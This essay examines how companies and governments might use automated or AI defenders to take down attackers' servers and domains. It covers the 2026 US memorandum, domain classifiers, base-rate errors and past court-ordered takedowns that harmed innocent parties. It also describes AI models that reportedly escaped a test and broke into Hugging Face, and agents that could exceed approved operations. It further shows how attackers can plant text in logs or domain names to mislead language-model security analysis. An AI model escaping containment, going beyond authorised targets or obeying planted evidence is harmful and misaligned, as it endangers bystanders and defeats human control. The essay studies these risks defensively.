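On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, that would let American companies break into foreign criminals' systems on the government's behalf. It orders the National Coordination Center, a federal law enforcement body, to create a programme under two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. A company signs a contract with either department, proposes an operation and carries it out if the directors approve.

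The programme allows two kinds of operation. In a cyber surveillance operation, a company enters a system without its owner's permission to collect information and tries to stay undetected. A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or the data on them. Effects operations include every kind of takedown in the invented case and much more. For example, a company could propose to wipe the criminal's server as well as disconnect it.

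Lawyers distinguish this from "hacking back", in which the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's systems on its own initiative. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) explains that the memorandum does not authorise hacking back. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) compares the arrangement to the use of contractors. The companies supply the skill and tools but act under the government's authority.

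#### Vetted companies

The programme's procedures must set minimum standards for technical proficiency, experience of cyber operations, secure premises, staff vetting and general reliability. The directors must reassess each company at least once a year, and the departments may also demand a bond of at least $1 million. These standards cover the company and its staff but not the software it uses, and the memorandum never mentions AI. The directors can add any other factor relevant to whether a company will perform well, so they could, but need not, require it to test its AI agents before using them.

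#### Foreign criminal targets

A target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, American people or American interests. It must not be part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under the direction of one. The memorandum requires officials to assume that a group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

That assumption makes operations easier to approve, and it is most likely to be wrong where a mistake would be most dangerous. *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) explains that criminal hackers in Russia are difficult to separate from the state. A gang that takes half its orders from an intelligence service would still qualify as a target, because the service does not wholly direct it. An AI system could easily apply this rule, since a lack of evidence counts in favour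 of acting, but a system that finds no government connection might have searched badly.

The definition also describes a group of people, while an operation acts on machines. Criminals rent servers, share them with legitimate businesses and hijack other people's, so someone has to establish that a particular machine serves the group. The memorandum leaves the method to the procedures and a classified annex, whose details are not publicly known, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*. The rules for deciding who counts as a target may therefore stay secret from the people who could point out errors in them.

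#### Excluded outcomes

The directors may not approve an operation that would result in what the memorandum calls a critical outcome. An operation has a critical outcome if it is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.

This is a high threshold because the harm must be both severe and probable. An operation with a one in ten chance of shutting down a hospital's computers might not be "likely" to injure anyone. Cutting off large numbers of innocent customers, as Microsoft did in the No-IP case, would not count unless someone was physically harmed. The directors can refuse such operations, but the memorandum does not require them to.

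A company must also notify the coordination centre at once if it comes to believe, on reasonable grounds, that an approved operation *may* have a critical outcome. The threshold for reporting is sensibly lower than the threshold for refusing approval. But the clause does not require the company to stop the operation. An AI agent that followed it literally would send a warning and continue, so the procedures or the company's own instructions would need to require a pause.

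#### Written approval of every operation

The two directors must coordinate before either approves an operation. The procedures must require them to "review every cyber operations package" and to give the company written approval and direction before it acts. Unlike Japan's law, the published text has no emergency exception. It also differs from proposals to approve whole categories of action in advance, because the directors must review each package.

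However, it does not define a package. The procedures will supply standard templates, and one package might cover a single server or all 20,000 computers in a botnet. The directors approve the plan but need not approve each command the company sends to carry it out, and no clause requires a person to send those commands. A company could use an AI agent to gather the evidence, write the proposal and, after two officials had signed it, conduct the whole operation.

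The best argument against this reading is the memorandum's requirement that the procedures ensure the government's "complete oversight and control" of the companies' performance. The government arguably can't have complete control of an agent that makes hundreds of choices a minute unless an official can at least watch and interrupt it. On that view, the memorandum would require a human on the loop. But supervisors can also control an agent by limiting it beforehand, for example to a fixed list of servers and commands. The procedures could adopt either approach, and until they do, a company can't be sure how much supervision an agent needs.

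A package, like a court order, can list its targets or describe them. If it lists twelve servers by address, an agent that finds a thirteenth must ask for another approval. If it covers "servers that issue commands to this malware", the agent could treat the thirteenth as already approved. The agent would then be deciding what to attack, instead of two officials.

There is a legal reason for this control. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts a law enforcement agency's lawfully authorised "investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" (Cyber Policy Portal, *Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*), and the memorandum describes the companies' operations in almost the same words. ComplexDiscovery notes that the exemption does not expressly cover private parties working under an agency's direction, and that no prosecution or civil suit has tested whether it does. A company's claim to be doing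 the agency's work weakens as an agent departs further from what the directors approved.

#### Automation "wherever appropriate"

The memorandum's only sentence on automation tells the coordination centre to use it "to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", in accordance with the law and the memorandum's other requirements. Crowell & Moring read the memorandum as a whole as encouraging automation, and warn that AI agents in offensive operations are more likely to exceed what the government approved, with penalties accumulating "at machine speed". The warning is reasonable, but the sentence on automation is addressed only to the government's own centre, and neither invites companies to use autonomous agents nor stops them from doing so.

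The centre could use automation to check that two agencies are not working against the same server, or to summarise proposals for the directors. It could not let software approve packages, because the directors are required to review every one. Automation could still weaken that review. If companies use AI to write proposals and the centre uses AI to summarise them, two directors might sign dozens a day after reading only a paragraph on each.

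#### Stopping after a mistake

If a company discovers that it has exceeded the limits of an approved operation, it must stop the operation, apply minimisation procedures (rules limiting what collected information it may keep and use) and notify the coordination centre, which then tells the Justice Department. The memorandum gives three examples, all involving accidental targeting of an American, a system in the United States or a system under an American's control. If a planned activity would involve an American or raise a constitutional question, the company must first get any necessary authorisation, including a judge's where the law requires it.

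The duty begins when the company *discovers* the error. An agent that never checks who owns a machine will not discover the error, so the duty would have no effect unless the company built that check into the agent. Stopping also achieves little once the agent has sent a delete command. A company could reduce this risk by having the agent act on a few machines first and confirm the results before continuing.

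Foreign bystanders get less protection. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* says a participating company might hit a foreign business by mistake. The memorandum's examples do not include a hacked router in a Portuguese hotel. The company would have to stop only if the approved package prohibited action against such machines.

#### The programme in December 2026

The directors had 60 days to write the procedures, a deadline that falls on 11 October 2026 according to Paul, Weiss's *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage in Certain*. The memorandum forbids any operation that does not comply with the procedures, so the programme cannot lawfully begin without them. Four days after the deadline, the administration was still finding people to lead the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders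 for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026). No operation under the programme appears to have become public by early December. The first status report is due in February 2027 and goes to two White House officials, not the public.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether the effort succeeds. For a company with an AI defender, the most important missing details are what a package may contain and whether an official must be able to interrupt the AI. No company should treat the memorandum alone as permission to act.

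### Independent approval in Japan, a judge in Britain

Japan's parliament passed its active cyber defence legislation in May 2025. The legislation lets specially designated police officers, and the Self-Defense Forces in the most serious cases, access and disable servers that attackers are using. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission created for the purpose. When there is no time to wait, they may act first but must notify the commission afterwards.

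In the American programme, the officials who approve an operation belong to the departments that run it, so they have an interest in its success. Nobody outside the executive branch has to see the package unless it raises a question that requires a judge. Japan's commission does not have this conflict of interest because it runs no operations of its own. But its decisions depend on the quality of the information it receives, and its members will face the same difficulty as American judges in testing a technical claim within a few hours.

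Japan's emergency exception is harder to reconcile with autonomous systems. It works if emergencies are rare and a responsible officer decides that one exists. But an hour's wait for approval will nearly always seem too long when software can respond in seconds. If the system also assesses urgency, it effectively decides whether it needs permission. An agency that wanted to use AI under such a law could have a person judge the urgency and let the software prepare everything else.

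In Britain, Nominet, the registry for .uk, already suspends domain names at the request of the police under its own terms, without a court order. Such voluntary arrangements work less well with companies abroad, which often insist on a court order. The government therefore introduced the Crime and Policing Bill in 2025, which would let judges order the suspension of domain names and IP addresses used for serious crime when the police or another investigating agency applies.

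A judge still has to decide each application, so this is not standing authority. Software can gather the evidence before the decision and carry out the suspension after it. The power over IP addresses needs particular care, because the judge will know about other websites at the same address only if the application mentions them.

### When the server is abroad

A state may enforce its laws only on its own territory unless another state agrees. Even with an American warrant, American police need Brazil's consent to unplug a server in a São Paulo data centre. It is less clear whether they need consent to enter the same server over the internet, because governments disagree about how far the principle applies when nobody crosses a border and nothing is damaged. France says that unauthorised entry into systems on its territory can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has denied that international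 law contains a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations.

Many takedowns avoid the problem. If the hypothetical criminal's server is in São Paulo but the domain ends in .com, an American court can order the registry in Virginia to suspend the name, and the bots will lose contact with the server without anyone touching a machine in Brazil. American networks can also block the address, or the FBI can ask the Brazilian police to seize the server. Asking the police respects Brazil's authority best, but it is often the slowest option and depends on Brazil's willingness to help, so the hardest cases involve countries that protect the criminals.

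The August memorandum is meant for those cases. It requires operations to comply with the "international obligations of the United States", but there is disagreement over what those are, so the requirement leaves it largely unclear which operations are allowed. The ban on critical outcomes excludes only operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack, and an intrusion can violate a country's sovereignty without doing any of these. The State Department helps check that operations do not conflict with one another, but the published text does not require anyone to seek permission from the country where the server is located, or even to inform it.

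American approval does not protect a company from foreign law either. The law enforcement exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only an offence under American law, and a Brazilian prosecutor has no reason to honour it. An engineer who followed the directors' written instructions could still be arrested on a trip abroad. Steptoe also warn that operations against criminal groups could lead hostile states to step up their own attacks, and that these might target companies in the programme. If the United States claims the right to send private companies into servers overseas, it will find it hard to object when other governments do the same to American servers.

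Japan's law deals with part of this problem by requiring the police to consult the foreign minister before they act against a server outside the country. Someone responsible for relations with the other state therefore considers them, although that state gets no say. An AI system can list the diplomatic risks of disabling a server in a particular country, but it has no standing to accept them on the government's behalf.

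An autonomous system would also need to know where each machine is, which is often difficult. Databases that match IP addresses to countries contain errors, criminals route their traffic through other people's computers, and cloud companies move data between countries. The consequences of an error depend on the source of authority. The Coreflood order covered only computers in the United States, whereas a company in the August programme has to stop if it finds that it has hit a computer in the United States. A botnet with victims in Ohio and Portugal could require both kinds of permission, and the software would have to determine whether each computer was in the United States before sending it anything.

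## Identifying the right target

All these permissions assume that the defender has found the right machine, but attackers rarely work from their own machines. A criminal might reach a bank through a dentist's hacked website, a family's router and a rented server. The bank's logs usually record which machine connected to it, but much less about who owns that machine and who else depends on it. A defender needs to know both before taking anything down.

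### Why the apparent source misleads

Aspen Digital, in an essay on hacking back, says organised attackers use other people's infrastructure without the owners' knowledge: commercial cloud services, hijacked home and small office routers, and VPNs, which relay their customers' traffic. This hides the attackers' location and makes them harder to block, because few companies can refuse all traffic from a major cloud provider.

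Domains are a partial exception, because criminals can cheaply buy their own. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) examined 1.52 million domains that at least five security scanners had flagged between January and May 2026. They estimate that attackers had registered about 89 per cent of them and hacked the rest.

But a criminal's own domain often points to a shared address, as in the invented case with its 300 small businesses. Two addresses in the study each served more than 230,000 malicious domains. They appear to belong to Cloudflare, a company whose servers receive visitors' requests and pass them on to its customers' websites. A defender who looks up such a domain finds Cloudflare's address, not the criminal's server. Mashood and Nabeel think there is so much abuse that takedowns should be automated and coordinated with the big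 hosting networks. That seems sensible, because those networks can tell their customers apart.

People can share a domain as well as an IP address. Some services give free subdomains of a single domain to thousands of unrelated users, and suspending that domain to stop one of them disconnects them all.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. The programmer Simon Willison, summarising the company's later timeline, writes that the agent controlled the whole campaign from one outside sandbox and sent its traffic out through it.

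That sandbox belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer had built an application that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. The agent stayed inside that customer's part of the system and did not affect Modal's other customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Modal's technology chief confirmed the connection on 28 July, about two weeks after the intrusion ended.

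If Hugging Face had used an automatic defender with permission to disable whatever was attacking it, the obvious target would have been the customer's application. Disabling it would have cut off that customer's legitimate users along with the agent. A cruder system might have targeted all of Modal's addresses and disrupted companies unconnected to the attack. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes the parties whose systems the agent breached as innocent third parties.

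On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models, which had escaped from a test, were involved, according to Fortune (2026), so there was no criminal behind the sandbox either. Five days earlier, in its first public statement, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days and to separate real damage from decoy activity. The analysis was apparently accurate about what the agent had done, but it did not reveal who was running it.

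Without knowing who was responsible, Hugging Face could have blocked the sandbox's traffic on its own network and asked Modal to stop the application. A counterstrike needs much better evidence, which may become harder to collect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that attackers already divide the steps of an attack among several AI models and platforms, so no single company can observe the whole attack. They also expect attacking agents to blend in with the legitimate agents that companies run on their own networks.

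### Sorting Avalanche's domains

The Avalanche takedown gave researchers a rare chance to test automated targeting against investigators' decisions. Avalanche was a criminal hosting network that served 21 malware families and controlled an estimated one million machines when authorities dismantled it on 30 November 2016. They arrested five people and took 260 servers offline, but the infected computers stayed infected and kept generating new domain names to try to contact. Anyone who registered the right name could have revived a botnet. So each year the authorities calculated the names that the malware would generate over the following year, about 850,000, and dealt with them all in advance.

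Nobody had registered most of the domain names the malware generated, so registries could simply block them. A few thousand already had owners. Some of the malware's formulas produce short strings or combine dictionary words, so they can generate the names of real websites. One formula was due to generate arbres.com, French for "trees", on 9 March 2018. Prosecutors had to check the registered names by hand. Excluding names that security organisations had already sinkholed, they judged 1,397 of 2,542 to be harmless in 2017, and 1,014 of 1,416 in 2018. Seizing all of them would have been a mistake in most cases. A court order that covers whatever a formula generates therefore needs an exception for names that innocent people already own.

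*A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) presents a classifier to take over most of the checking. It uses 36 features of each domain, including the length of its name, its age, how long the owner has paid for it, how often people look it up and whether the Internet Archive has copies of its pages. Honest owners tend to keep a domain for years and build something on it, while criminals buy one cheaply shortly before they need it. The researchers trained the classifier on the investigators' past decisions. It combines many small decision trees into a score for how likely a domain is to be malicious.

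The takedown's fixed date made the task harder because the authorities had to decide about every name by 30 November, which could be a year before the malware would try to contact it. A criminal's domain might still be idle, so the classifier couldn't use bot traffic or a working command-and-control server as evidence. The researchers also avoided visiting the websites, because a visit might have warned the criminals. That left mostly circumstantial evidence about each domain's age, upkeep and popularity. The harmless domains that the classifier wrongly flagged tended to be young.

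The study's headline accuracy of 97.6 per cent is for the classifier and human investigators working together. A model trained only on the 2017 decisions classified 84.3 per cent of the 2018 domains correctly, which is modest, since calling every domain harmless would have scored 72 per cent. Of the domains the model flagged, 29 per cent were harmless, and it missed 24 per cent of the malicious ones. The same method had scored 93.4 per cent when trained and tested on 2017 domains, so one year of change in how people register and use domains lowered its accuracy by nine points.

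To reach 97.6 per cent, people first labelled 15 per cent of the new domains to train the classifier, and later checked the cases it was least sure about. They handled about 34 per cent of the domains in the 2018 test, and about 23 per cent when the authorities used the classifier for the 2019 takedown. Both figures assume a target error rate of 2 per cent. With a target of 0.5 per cent, people had to decide 64 per cent of the cases.

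Even the combined process wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless domains, or about 23 of the 1,014 in the 2018 round. The true rate could differ, because the researchers treated the investigators' decisions as correct and could not detect mistakes in them. They did not calculate accuracy for 2019 because the classifier had influenced the decisions they would have tested it against. Any organisation that automates takedowns will have the same difficulty measuring accuracy unless people regularly judge a sample of cases without seeing the software's answer.

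### Hacked sites and criminals' own domains

The harmless owners in the Avalanche data had just chosen unlucky names. An owner whose website has been hacked is in a worse position, because an attacker really is using the site. ICANN, SIDN Labs' *Distinguishing exploited from malicious domain names using COMAR* and the DNS Abuse Institute's *Compromised Sites and Malicious Registrations* all treat such a site differently from a domain that a criminal registered.

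*COMAR*, a 2020 study by Maroofi, Korczyński and colleagues, describes a system for distinguishing hacked domains from those registered by criminals. The researchers labelled 2,329 domains from phishing and malware blocklists by hand. Hacked sites made up 42 per cent of the phishing domains and 57 per cent of the malware domains, so suspending all the malware domains would have affected more victims than criminals. The study cites earlier research in which more than half of hosting companies' responses to hacked sites were to suspend or close the customer's account.

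Even people found the labelling difficult. One homepage showed only a database error, which could have meant a broken business website or a criminal's attempt to fill an empty page. The researchers came back ten days later, found the site repaired and classified it as hacked. A defender that has to act within seconds cannot wait to see whether the owner fixes the site.

COMAR uses 38 features, all from public sources. Unlike the Avalanche classifier, it visits each website, which gives it its best evidence. Real businesses' websites tend to have many internal links, more content and several web technologies, while criminals often put up little more than the malicious page. The better of its two models was 97 per cent accurate on phishing domains and 96 per cent on malware domains.

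The study also reports a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent, which is easy to misread because a false positive here is a criminal's domain that COMAR misclassifies as a hacked site. That error may give the criminal more time, but it doesn't take down an innocent owner's site. COMAR made the more harmful error, classifying a hacked site as a criminal's own, for about 3 to 5 per cent of hacked sites. In one case, an intruder had replaced the site's homepage, removing much of the evidence that would have protected its owner.

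COMAR excludes free subdomain and dynamic DNS services, where many people use names under one domain. That was reasonable for a study of who registered a domain, but it means COMAR doesn't help with shared domains like those in Microsoft's No-IP case.

### Newer methods

Later studies have classified more domains but have done less to settle which belong to criminals and which to hacked victims. Mashood and Nabeel classified 1.52 million domains, counting a domain as hacked if it was at least three years old or among the 500,000 most popular. Maroofi and colleagues had found that about 32 per cent of hacked domains were hacked within a year of registration. If that is still true, Mashood and Nabeel wrongly counted many hacked domains as registered by criminals. Correcting for this alone would raise their estimate of the share of domains that were hacked from 10.7 per cent to about 16 per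 cent.

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) looks for phishing domains that contain a brand name, imitate an existing domain, look random or belong to a bulk purchase. These signs are more useful against phishing gangs, which need many names, than against a botnet that needs only one working name at a time. Le Pochat and colleagues found that criminals had registered 93.5 per cent of Avalanche's malicious domains in groups of fewer than ten per day at any one registrar.

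Large language models can read a suspicious website much as an analyst would, but they have trouble recognising when its owner is innocent. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) tested four models on domains connected with 36 brands. Working from memory, the models wrongly classified between 74 and 92 per cent of the brands' own domains as not belonging to the brands. Access to current registration records cut the error to between 20 and 33 per cent. The paper recommends checking ownership before asking whether a domain is malicious. This is good advice, but a company that suspended every domain that failed the check would still suspend many legitimate ones.

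In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), two models wrongly flagged only 0.82 and 1.23 per cent of harmless websites, partly because they classified 51 and 31 per cent of the harmless sites as uncertain. Today's models are probably better, but a system that acts without human approval still needs a rule for the uncertain cases that a person would otherwise review.

### When half the takedowns are wrong

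A very accurate detector can still take down as many harmless domains as malicious ones. Suppose it examines 1,000,000 domains, of which 1,000 are malicious, and it catches 99 per cent of the malicious domains but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 990 malicious domains and 999 harmless ones, so about half of its takedowns will be wrong.

The reason is that harmless domains outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1. If *p* is the share of domains that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then the share of takedowns that are right is:

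*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is this small, the false-positive rate matters far more than the catch rate. Catching every malicious domain would add only ten correct takedowns. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent would prevent about 900 wrong takedowns, and 91 per cent of those that remained would be correct.

| Malicious domains per million | False-positive rate | Malicious domains flagged | Harmless domains flagged | Takedowns that are right |
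|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.82% | 990 | 8,192 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 99,000 | 900 | 99% |

The third row combines the better false-positive rate from the 2025 test of language models with the generous assumption that the model catches 99 per cent of malicious domains. About eight in nine of the model's takedowns would be wrong.

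The last row is close to what a registrar would face if it checked only newly registered names. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* found that 10 per cent of the nearly 85 million generic domains registered in 2025 were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. With so many malicious names, the detector that was wrong half the time is right 99 per cent of the time. A takedown software vendor can therefore quote an impressive figure that means little in another setting, so the buyer should ask how common malicious domains were in the test.

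A defender can make it more likely that a flagged domain is malicious by narrowing the search before using the detector, for example to domains that infected machines have contacted. A second check also helps if it relies on different evidence. If it also wrongly flagged only one harmless domain in 1,000, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, the 999 wrong takedowns would fall to about one. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap, because two detectors that both treat new domains as suspicious will tend to flag the same harmless ones, such as a new bakery's website.

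Very low error rates are also hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.01 per cent, a tester would need to run it on about 30,000 confirmed harmless domains without a mistake. The 2018 Avalanche round had 1,014 harmless domains, so a perfect score on them would have shown only that the rate was probably below 0.3 per cent. The acceptable rate depends on the action, since a ten-minute block does less harm than a seizure.

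### Provoked takedowns

An adversary can deliberately cause the errors that the base-rate calculation treats as accidents. By making an innocent party look guilty, the adversary can get a defender to attack that party.

Tor is an anonymity network whose volunteers run relays that pass on users' traffic. In October 2024, someone scanned computers across the internet using packets with false return addresses, so that the scans seemed to come from Tor relays. The sender of a packet writes its return address, and the recipient can't tell from the packet alone whether it is genuine. gus (2024) explains in *Defending the Tor network* that the aim was to provoke abuse complaints. According to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*, the scans triggered automated complaints to internet providers, and some relays went offline as a result.

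Tor Project's *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* says that only a few relays went down temporarily and that Tor's users noticed no effect. But finding the source of the spoofed packets and shutting it down took until 7 November, more than two weeks after the first complaints. The systems that sent the complaints could only message providers. If they had been able to disconnect the relays themselves, the attacker might have done much more harm with the same effort.

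The attack mostly imitated relays that normally connect only to other parts of Tor and have no reason to scan outside computers. A defender that identified the supposed attackers as such relays might have become suspicious. An automatic system can make this check in seconds, perhaps more reliably than a tired employee, but only if someone has built the check into the system.

A defender can also target the wrong party when every log entry is genuine. The Modal customer's sandbox really did attack Hugging Face, so checking the return address more carefully would not have protected the customer. In the Avalanche investigation, some of the malware got past filters by making its traffic look as if it was going to sixt.com, a car rental company's website, and investigators had to recognise that the company was not involved. Le Pochat and colleagues also note that criminals can point an idle domain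 at an address on a harmless network. A defender that blocked every address connected with a malicious domain would then block whoever was using that address.

Language models add another weakness, because the suspect wrote some of the text they read as evidence. *ClaimMirage* (2026) examines how claims within a domain name can change a model's judgement of whether the domain is dangerous, and cites research in which text in log fields altered a model's security analysis. Criminals could use this to look innocent. They could also make someone else look guilty, particularly if a model treats an accusation in a log as fact. Developers can limit the problem by separating evidence from instructions and checking the model's answer against records that the suspect doesn't control.

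Planted evidence can fool human investigators too, but an automatic defender carries an added danger because it responds the same way every time. An adversary who discovers what triggers it can use it repeatedly, against many targets, before anyone notices. The defender should therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake. An adversary can forge a return address with little effort but cannot easily erase a clinic's ten years of registration records and archived pages. A business that opened last month has no such history, so a classifier may mistake its new domain and half-finished website for a criminal's.

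## How court-ordered takedowns have harmed innocent parties

A defender can correctly identify malicious domain names and still harm people unconnected to them. In three well-documented failures of court-ordered takedowns, investigators had found real abuse, but the way they acted on it caused the damage. People made every decision in these cases, with lawyers and agents preparing the applications, judges signing the orders and engineers carrying them out.

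| | No-IP, 2014 | mooo.com, 2011 | Citadel, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked the court | Microsoft | US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Microsoft, working with the FBI |
| What they took | 23 domains of one provider | One domain with about 84,000 subdomains | More than 4,000 domains |
| What broke | Customers' sites and devices became unreachable | Innocent sites displayed a notice about child abuse material | Researchers lost sinkholes they used to warn victims |
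| Time to repair | About four days | Two days, plus up to three for the notice to disappear | Microsoft promised to share its own data instead |
| What they admitted | A "technical error" | An inadvertent seizure | No error, but a need to develop coordination |

### No-IP, June 2014

No-IP, a dynamic DNS service run by Vitalwerks Internet Solutions, gives a fixed name to a computer whose IP address keeps changing, as most home addresses do. For example, a customer who wants to watch a security camera from work picks a hostname such as example.no-ip.org, and No-IP updates the record whenever the camera's address changes. Criminals use the service for the same reason, to keep their computers reachable when the addresses change. No-IP had about 18 million users, who shared a small number of parent domains.

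Microsoft was pursuing two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus. It said that criminals had used No-IP to infect and steal data from more than 7.4 million Windows users, and that No-IP hosted 93 per cent of the domains the botnets used (Lemos, 2014, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*). Microsoft applied to a federal court in Nevada for an ex parte order on 19 June and got it on 26 June (Microsoft's announcement, reposted in MajorGeeks' *Microsoft serves federal court order to take down No-IP domains*). It took control of the domains on 30 June.

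Microsoft told the court that legitimate users would barely be affected. EFF quotes it as promising to let traffic through to other subdomains, "if there are any such sub-domains at all". A reader comment on Ullrich's *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (2014) reproduces what appears to be a longer passage from Microsoft's brief, which argues that any legitimate activity would continue "with no disruption" and that Vitalwerks would suffer no harm because it earned no known income from its free service. But No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) says the seized domains also served paying customers.

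Microsoft also accused Vitalwerks of negligence, arguing that it should have collected every user's real name, address and telephone number and put them in a public database. EFF replied that no such duty exists and that, under Microsoft's theory, almost every free service on the internet would be negligent. After hearing only from Microsoft, the judge found that the company was likely to win on negligence and on a trademark claim. Techdirt's *Microsoft Insists That No-IP 'Outage' Was Due To A 'Technical Error'* quotes the finding.

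The order required the registries to list Microsoft's servers as the authority for all 23 domains, so every lookup of a hostname under those domains then went to Microsoft. Its servers were supposed to sinkhole the malicious hostnames, about 22,000 by No-IP's account, and forward all other lookups to No-IP. This meant Microsoft had to handle traffic for millions of hostnames in order to filter those 22,000. No-IP said it usually handled billions of queries a day, and each billion a day is more than 11,000 a second.

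The forwarding failed. No-IP counted nearly 5 million hostnames that stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices that became unreachable. The second figure probably reflects the harm better, since many of the hostnames may have pointed to no working machine. Both figures come from a party to the dispute, but Microsoft gave no number of its own and acknowledged only that "some customers" had lost service. EFF calculated that 99.6 per cent of the affected hostnames had no connection with the botnets.

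In comments under No-IP's account, one customer described losing access to the cameras used to check on an elderly mother who lived alone. A small company wrote that its customers could not reach its telephone system for days. Another customer reported having to reconfigure machines at several remote sites. Nobody seems to have verified these stories, but they fit the ordinary uses of the service, and a count of hostnames does not show this kind of harm.

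#### Microsoft's account and No-IP's

Microsoft publicly described the cause of the forwarding failure only as a technical error, while No-IP blamed misconfigured servers. Microsoft had worked with the networking company A10 Networks to prepare a system for heavy traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Ullrich, writing the day after the takeover, thought Microsoft had overestimated what Azure could handle. A load test would have revealed a shortage of capacity, and moving one domain before the other 22 would probably have revealed either a shortage or a misconfiguration.

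Microsoft and No-IP also disagreed about when the outage ended. Microsoft said it had restored all service by 6 a.m. Pacific time on 1 July. No-IP called this false and published a chart of the continuing failures. On 2 July No-IP and its lawyers contacted Microsoft, which agreed to have the registries return the domains before a court ordered it to. The registries returned 22 domains that day and the last on 3 July. No-IP expected full recovery to take up to another day because other networks keep copies of old DNS records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Error Plunged No-IP Punters Into Darkness* mentions a denial-of-service attack on No-IP, which may have contributed to the delay.

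Microsoft and No-IP disagreed most sharply over whether Microsoft had needed to go to court. Microsoft's lawyer Richard Boscovich said No-IP had not done enough about the abuse despite numerous reports from the security community. No-IP said Microsoft had never contacted it, although the two companies had an open line of communication, and that its abuse team would have removed the hostnames if Microsoft had emailed. No-IP also found that only a fraction of the 22,000 hostnames were still active, which it took as evidence that its abuse team had already banned many of them, though criminals may have abandoned others.

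Dynamic DNS can look like a haven for criminals or a service used mostly by innocent people, depending on whether one measures requests or domains. Cisco classified 20 per cent of dynamic DNS requests as malicious, compared with 1 per cent of all web traffic, but OpenDNS, a security company, found that on average only 4 per cent of dynamic DNS domains were malicious.

The companies settled on 9 July and agreed to disable the malicious subdomains permanently. In an update to Boscovich's original announcement, Microsoft (2014) said it was confident that Vitalwerks had not been knowingly involved, acknowledged the outages and expressed regret for "any inconvenience". According to the joint statement in No-IP's *Vitalwerks and Microsoft Reach Settlement*, Microsoft had identified malware that No-IP had missed, and No-IP acted immediately once it received the evidence. Microsoft was therefore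 right that No-IP's detection had gaps, but emailing No-IP the list of malicious subdomains would probably have achieved most of what the lawsuit did.

### mooo.com, February 2011

FreeDNS, another provider of free subdomains, let the public create names under mooo.com. According to its statement in HuffPost's *U.S. Anti-Child Pornography Operation Accidentally Shuts Down 84,000 Sites*, the domain was suspended at about 9.30 p.m. Pacific time on Friday 11 February 2011. ICE had obtained a seizure warrant from a federal judge in an operation against websites with child abuse material. Visitors to some 84,000 subdomains, most of them personal sites and small businesses, saw a government notice announcing the seizure and warning that distributing or possessing child pornography carried up to 30 years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

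Site owners noticed first, and TorrentFreak reported that one quickly assured visitors that the site had never carried such material. The authorities reversed the seizure on Sunday, but the notice took another three days to disappear everywhere. Even then, Bing search results linked innocent sites with the accusation. A business whose customers had seen the accusation could not simply resume where it had left off, as No-IP's customers could once their hostnames worked again.

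The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent agency, then issued a press release celebrating the takedown of ten domains without mentioning the other sites. About a week after the seizure, an ICE official emailed some journalists a short statement that innocent sites had been "inadvertently seized for a period of time". Reason's *Web of Libel* notes that the official did not mention the accusation against the sites' owners. According to Techdirt's *ICE Finally Admits It Totally Screwed Up* (2011), the authorities said they were reviewing the seizure to avoid future mistakes.

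ICE did not publicly explain how the whole domain got on the list. Reason writes that ten of the 84,000 sites were under suspicion. But ICE's statement, as a Techdirt reader quoted it, describes ten target websites in the whole operation, so as few as one may have been under mooo.com. The most likely explanation is that someone wrote down the parent domain instead of the subdomain, and that neither the agents nor the judge asked who else used it.

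Techdirt argued that a hearing with both sides present would have prevented the mistake. It probably would have, but contacting FreeDNS privately might have been enough. FreeDNS said it had never allowed such material, and it could have removed the suspect's subdomain without affecting the others.

### Citadel, June 2013

Citadel was malware that stole online banking details. In June 2013, under an order from a federal court in North Carolina, Microsoft worked with the FBI and took over more than 4,000 domains that Citadel's operators had used, redirecting them to Microsoft's own servers. Other defenders already controlled some of those domains.

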